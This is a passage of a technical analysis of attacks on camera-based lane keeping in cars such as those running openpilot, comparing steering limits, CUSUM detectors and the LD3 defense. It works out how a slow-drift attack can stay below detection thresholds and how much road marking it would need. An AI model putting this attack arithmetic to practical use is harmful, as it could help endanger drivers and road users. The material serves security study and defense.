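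A driver who notices the attack can therefore overpower the false steering, but the torque limit does not slow the attack much. At 30 m/s, the typical car used above reaches 3 m/s² when the steering wheel turns only about 7°, though the exact angle varies with tyre behaviour. The relation between torque and acceleration also depends on speed, tyres and the banking of the road, so a torque limit is a poor substitute for a direct limit on acceleration. In openpilot, the torque limit already prevents the car from following some sharp bends.

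The driver also has to have their hands ready. Under Regulation 79, a lane-keeping system has up to 15 seconds after the driver lets go of the wheel to show its first warning. At 30 m/s, a car travels 450 m in that time, but an attack that steers the car at the limits takes it out of its lane within about 30 m.

Switching the system off does not by itself keep the car in its lane either. In openpilot, pressing the brake pedal makes the panda block further steering commands at once, but the car is still pointing towards the line. Doing nothing is safe only if the driver is already steering or can take over before the car leaves the lane, though comma.ai argues in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that it is "always a safe option" in a Level 2 system.

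### Tests against perception attacks

The Camry test described earlier is the most direct test of steering limits against a false lane. Sato and colleagues introduced the error before the limits were applied, and the limits prevented none of the ten collisions, as the calculations above would predict.

In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested safety mechanisms for speed instead of steering. They attacked openpilot's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, by altering the live camera images so that openpilot misjudged that vehicle's distance and speed and accelerated towards it. They timed the attack according to the traffic situation and recalculated the image changes as the car moved.

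Researchers ran openpilot in the CARLA driving simulator and added forward collision warning, automatic emergency braking and a simulated driver, because openpilot's standard simulation included none of these. Without intervention, the attack succeeded every time in four high-risk situations. With the interventions active, it still succeeded in 82.6% of cases. The same interventions stopped every attack that used random image changes or a standard gradient method.

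Zhou and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker than one who prints a road patch. Their attacker had access to the live camera images, for example through malicious software, and could therefore adapt the attack in every frame. The 82.6% therefore does not estimate how often a road patch would succeed. But the gap between the attacks suggests that tests with crude errors overstate how well safety mechanisms work, and such tests may also overstate how well steering limits work.

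Steering attacks also leave less time to intervene than attacks that make a car accelerate. A car travelling 30 m behind another at the same speed would take about 5.5 seconds to close the gap if it began accelerating at 2 m/s² (illustrative figures). Within the steering limits, an attacked car can reach the lane line in less than a fifth of that time.

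## Slow-drift attacks that stay below detection thresholds

Steering limits, and most of the alarms described so far, respond to sudden or large errors. An attacker who knows this can make the false lane depart from the true one so gradually that no single frame looks wrong, no jump test raises an alarm and the steering never nears its limits. Because every threshold has to allow for ordinary errors, a slow drift can stay within that allowance.

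### Two centimetres per frame

A gate that rejects any lane that moves sideways by more than 0.15 m from one frame to the next would pass a false lane that shifts by 0.02 m per frame. At 20 frames a second, the false lane would be 0.735 m from the true lane after about 37 frames, or 1.8 seconds. A car that followed it without lag would then reach the lane line on a highway. On a local road, where the car has only 0.285 m to spare, this would take 0.7 seconds.

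Steering limits do not prevent this attack. The false lane moves sideways at 0.4 m/s, so a car travelling at 20 m/s only has to point 1.1° away from the road's direction to follow it. The car can reach that sideways speed in about 0.6 seconds using less than half the permitted lateral acceleration.

A Kalman filter is no better at detecting slow drift. The simplified filter described earlier accepts jumps of up to 0.36 m. A steady shift of 2 cm per frame produces a residual of about 3 cm and a test value of 0.04, far below the limit of 5.02. A painted false line produces an even smaller residual because it stays fixed to the road.

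### Adding up small residuals

A gate judges each residual separately and then forgets it. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + |r_i| − b), with S_0 = 0

Here r_i is the residual at frame i and b is an allowance for ordinary error. The test raises an alarm when S_i exceeds a threshold τ. Residuals larger than b raise S_i and smaller ones lower it, but never below zero. Without the allowance, ordinary noise would raise S_i until the test gave a false alarm, so b has to be larger than the average residual in normal driving.

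With b at 0.6 m and τ at 0.1 m, a constant residual of 0.65 m adds 0.05 m per frame and triggers the alarm on the third frame. A constant residual of 0.59 m never triggers it because the total stays at zero, so an attacker can hold the residual just below b indefinitely without being detected.

The choice of residual r_i matters as much as the settings. If r_i is the difference between the detected lane and an independent reference, such as a map, it includes the whole drift so far. If it is the difference between the detected lane and a prediction based on earlier detections, it includes only the latest step, because the prediction drifts along with the false lane.

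### The bound for an attacker who is never detected

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) studied stealthy attackers in general in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. Their attacker knows the detector's model, test and thresholds, and always stays just below the alarm threshold. The detection rate is therefore zero by definition, so they instead measured how far an undetected attacker can push the system per unit of time and the average time between false alarms.

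If a test judges each residual separately, the attacker can move the measurement τ away from the prediction at every step without raising an alarm. CUSUM allows a deviation of τ + b once, and after that only b per step.

Urbina and colleagues falsified the water level reported from a tank in a water treatment testbed. The tank overflowed if the true level exceeded the reported one by 0.3 m. They ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each. CUSUM with b at 2 mm could prevent a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes, whereas the separate test prevented spills only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. They also found that a controller that corrects accumulated errors limited attacks on pumps and other actuators, but not attacks on sensors. A false lane is a sensor attack, so a better steering controller would not be enough to stop it.

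CUSUM suited the water tank because the tank's physics is simple and its sensor is precise. Lane detection is much noisier. In the simplified Kalman filter, the residual averages about 0.13 m in normal driving, so b has to be at least that large. An attacker could then move the filter's estimate by about 8 cm per frame, or 1.6 m/s, without raising an alarm. To make a 0.735 m drift take at least 10 seconds, the detector would have to limit this movement to 3.7 mm per frame. Keeping separate totals for errors to the left and to the right would allow a smaller b, since random errors partly cancel, but a lasting error, such as one from a slightly misaligned camera, would still add up.

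Two studies of simulated or modelled lane keeping confirm that an attacker who controls the data can evade detection. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) derives conditions under which an attack can push a system out of its safe region while staying hard to detect. In 1,000 lane-keeping experiments, neither CUSUM nor a chi-squared test raised alarms more often after the attack began than before. The chi-squared test squares each residual, much as the Kalman gate does.

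*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) describes an attacker who learns how the lane-position signal normally behaves from messages recorded on the car's internal network, then adds a gradual false offset to it. In simulation at 20 km/h, the vehicle moved up to 1.25 m sideways, beyond the lane edge 0.9 m from the centre, and stayed outside the lane for 9.2 seconds. Seven monitors, each set to a 1% false alarm rate, raised alarms at most 2.4% of the time, compared with 66 to 100% for cruder attacks. However, the study assumes that the attacker can read and rewrite the signal at every step, which a pattern on the road cannot do.

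### How LD3 compares position with lanes

An independent reference can limit the total drift instead of its speed. LD3, the positioning defense mentioned in earlier sections, works this way. As *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* describes it, LD3 uses the camera's lane lines to detect attacks such as FusionRipper, which falsify a self-driving car's position:

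1. The software looks up the car's estimated position on the map and calculates its offset from the lane centre, D_pos.
2. It calculates the same offset from the camera, D_cam, using the nearer of the two detected lines and the lane width given by the map. Where a lane splits, the wrongly detected line is usually the farther one.
3. It runs CUSUM on the difference between D_pos and D_cam, about 20 times a second.
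4. After an alarm, the car follows the lane centre and brakes at 4 m/s² until it stops.

While the car brakes, it still has to know where it is, and the alarm does not identify the false source. LD3 therefore combines both offsets in a Kalman filter and gives less weight to whichever has reported the larger deviations from the lane centre. The uncertainty it assigns to the position is

R_pos = λ · √(ΣD_pos / ΣD_cam) + (1 − λ) · P_pos

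The sums cover the sizes of recent deviations, P_pos is the uncertainty that the positioning software reports, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The formula for the camera swaps the two sources. LD3 does not rely on the reported uncertainties alone, because an attacker may be able to influence them.

They tested LD3 on recordings, in a simulator and on a vehicle:

| Test | Attacked runs | Attacks detected | False alarms | Deviation from lane centre with LD3 |
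|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | 562 | All | None | Above 0.7 m in 4 runs, but within the lane at the stop in all 562 |
| Recorded night drive | 98 | All | None in 98 unattacked segments | 0.17 m on average at the stop |
| Simulator, four scenarios | 40 | All | None | Average maximum of 0.43 to 0.69 m, depending on the scenario |
| Vehicle at 2 and 4 m/s | 6 | All | None | Average maximum of 0.27 and 0.36 m |

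The recorded drives included 344 attacks on local roads and 218 on highways, 170 of them with snow on the road. The average deviation at detection was below 0.5 m. Combining the sources mattered as much as detecting the attack, because when the car braked but kept steering by the false position, over 75% of the attacks on one highway drive still succeeded. The simulator runs had top speeds of 16 to 27 m/s, according to the project page for *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*. In these runs, the undefended car fell off the road or hit a tree, barrier or lane divider.

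The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. On the recorded drives, position and camera never differed by 0.6 m or more without an attack. The designers then set b to 0.6 m, so the total could not rise on any of those drives without one. The separate night drive was about 25 km long, so at 95% confidence its result does not rule out a false alarm about every 8 km.

The vehicle test, held in a car park, also did not test lane detection, because the software calculated the lane lines from the map and the vehicle's true position instead of finding them with a camera. The two published versions differ on how far the vehicle had moved when the attack was detected. The conference version gives about 0.5 m, and the extended version gives 0.07 m at 4 m/s and 0.02 m at 2 m/s.

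### A bound of 0.7 m, plus camera error

Only the extended version of *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* gives figures for an adaptive attacker. To avoid an alarm, the attacker has to satisfy

S_(i−1) + |r_i| − b ≤ τ

If the total starts at zero, the residual can reach at most τ + b, or 0.7 m, and only for one frame. The total then equals τ, so the attacker can sustain a residual of only b, or 0.6 m.

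Camera errors raise the bound. If the camera misplaces the car by 0.2 m in the attacker's favor, the true deviation can reach 0.9 m while the residual stays at 0.7 m. On the four recorded drives, an average camera error raised the bound to 0.82–0.99 m, and an error three standard deviations above the average raised it to 1.06–1.29 m.

The LD3 paper considers this effective because the attacks it studied aim to drive the car off the road, which takes 1.3 m of sideways movement on its local roads and 1.9 m on its highways. By the stricter standard of touching a lane line, the result is marginal. On a highway, the car can move 0.735 m before it touches the line. That is only 3.5 cm more than the basic bound of 0.7 m, so an average camera error takes the car over the line. On a local road, the car can move only 0.285 m, less than half the bound.

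Lowering b would not easily solve this. Suppose a developer sets b to 0.2 m for local roads, where the camera error averaged 0.12 to 0.14 m, and τ to 2 m, so that the test tolerates an ordinary error of half a metre for six frames. An attacker could let the car drift to 0.2 m unnoticed, then shift the lane by 2 cm per frame. The car would touch the line within five frames, and the total would be only 0.3 m by then.

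### When the attacker changes the road instead

LD3 protects cars that steer by their map position, while a lane-keeping system steers by the camera. The CUSUM arithmetic is the same for both, so a car with accurate positioning could use the test to limit how far a false lane moves it. A smartphone-grade receiver with an error of 4.9 m gives no useful bound, because b would have to exceed the width of the lane.

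Other parts of the defense carry over less well to lane keeping, because LD3 compares offsets beside the car, not the lane ahead. The test detects a false lane that always appears to run through the car's position, since D_cam stays near zero while D_pos grows. But if a patch bends the lane ahead and leaves the lines beside the car correct, both offsets agree even as the car steers out of its lane. A lane-keeping version would also have to compare the curves ahead.

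The rule for combining the sources could also give more weight to the wrong one. A lane-keeping system centres the car in whatever lane it detects, so under a slow drift the camera shows almost no deviation while the map correctly shows a growing one. If the recent average deviations are 0.05 m for the camera and 0.6 m for the map, and λ is 1, the rule gives the camera roughly 12 times the weight of the map. In the designers' test with dirty road patch errors, the car's maximum deviation averaged just 0.08 m, but in that test only the camera showed a large deviation.

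An attacker who places stickers on the road can also choose the location. Jing and colleagues picked an intersection, where there are no lane lines and LD3 switches off. LD3's designers argue that an attacker cannot aim for such places because the moment of success is unpredictable, and they found that only 15 of 1,813 attacks on positioning reached their goal where there were no lane lines. But that moment is unpredictable for attacks on positioning, not for stickers placed at a chosen spot. An attacker who has recorded the road beforehand could also find out where the camera makes large errors, which the designers call unrealistic.

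The LD3 paper excludes simultaneous attacks on position and lane detection, though it acknowledges that they could bypass the defense. It argues that an attacker could hardly know where to put a patch so that it takes effect exactly when the false satellite signals do. This argument is reasonable for FusionRipper but less convincing for an attacker who can alter the map at a chosen place.

### The length of road an attacker has to alter

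An attacker who marks the road surface needs a longer false lane to produce a slower drift. A car travelling at speed v for time T covers v·T metres, and the false lane has to continue for that whole distance. The table assumes a speed of 20 m/s and a steady drift of 0.735 m, and compares a patch 5.4 m wide, like the dirty road patch, with a pair of painted lines 12 cm wide.

| Drift time | Altered road | Shift per frame | Area of patch | Area of two lines |
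|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 50 m | 15 mm | 270 m² | 12 m² |
| 10 s | 200 m | 3.7 mm | 1,080 m² | 48 m² |
| 30 s | 600 m | 1.2 mm | 3,240 m² | 144 m² |

These are minimum lengths, because the camera also has to detect the false lane ahead of the car at the end of the drift. Halving the shift that a detector tolerates per frame doubles the minimum length, so a lower threshold can make a drift attack harder to set up even if it cannot stop it.

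Patches scale badly to slow drifts. The largest patch that Sato and colleagues tested was 36 m long, so a 10-second drift would need about five or six of them in a row. The pattern would also have to mislead the model for 200 frames instead of about 18, and by a small, controlled amount. In a typical car, turning the steering wheel by only about 0.08° is enough to bend the path evenly by 0.735 m over 10 seconds. The car also gains little sideways speed in a slow drift, so whenever the model detects the true lines again, the car steers back towards the centre.

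Paint is cheaper, and easier to control because its position on the road sets the size of the error. A line that moves 0.735 m sideways over 200 m diverges from the real one by 3.7 mm per metre, an angle of 0.2°. A strip 1 cm wide, like the one Jing and colleagues found sufficient, would cover 2 m² over that distance.

But their strip had no real lines near it. On a marked road, the false line would overlap a 12 cm real line for about the first 33 m and then run beside it as a second line. The model might keep following the real one, much as openpilot resisted single false stripes in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*. Removing or covering the real lines would avoid this problem, but it would take far more work and be far more visible.

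### Extra time for the driver

A slow drift gives an attentive driver more time to react than a fast one. Suppose the driver notices once the car is 0.3 m off centre (an illustrative figure). In a 2.5-second drift to the highway line, the driver then has 1.5 seconds before the car reaches the line, less than the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allow for a reaction. In a 10-second drift, the driver has 5.9 seconds, and in a 30-second drift, nearly 18. The driver has enough time to react once the drift lasts longer than about 4.2 seconds, which requires 84 m of altered road.

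A slower drift is harder to notice. The driver feels no sideways pull, and a lane departure warning that relies on the same lane detection model does not trigger. A 10-second drift is also shorter than the 15 seconds that UN Regulation 79 allows before the first hands-off warning.

Drivers also can't be relied on to spot the markings. In the shadow study, participants raised no alert in 80% of clear-weather trials with stripes and 86% of trials without them, so the stripes made an alert only slightly more likely. Those stripes were made of light instead of paint and ran parallel to the real markings. A false line that slowly diverges from a real one may look odder.

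No published experiment appears to have moved a car out of its lane with a slow drift created on the road surface. The road lengths and drift times above are calculations that assume the model follows the false lane in every frame.
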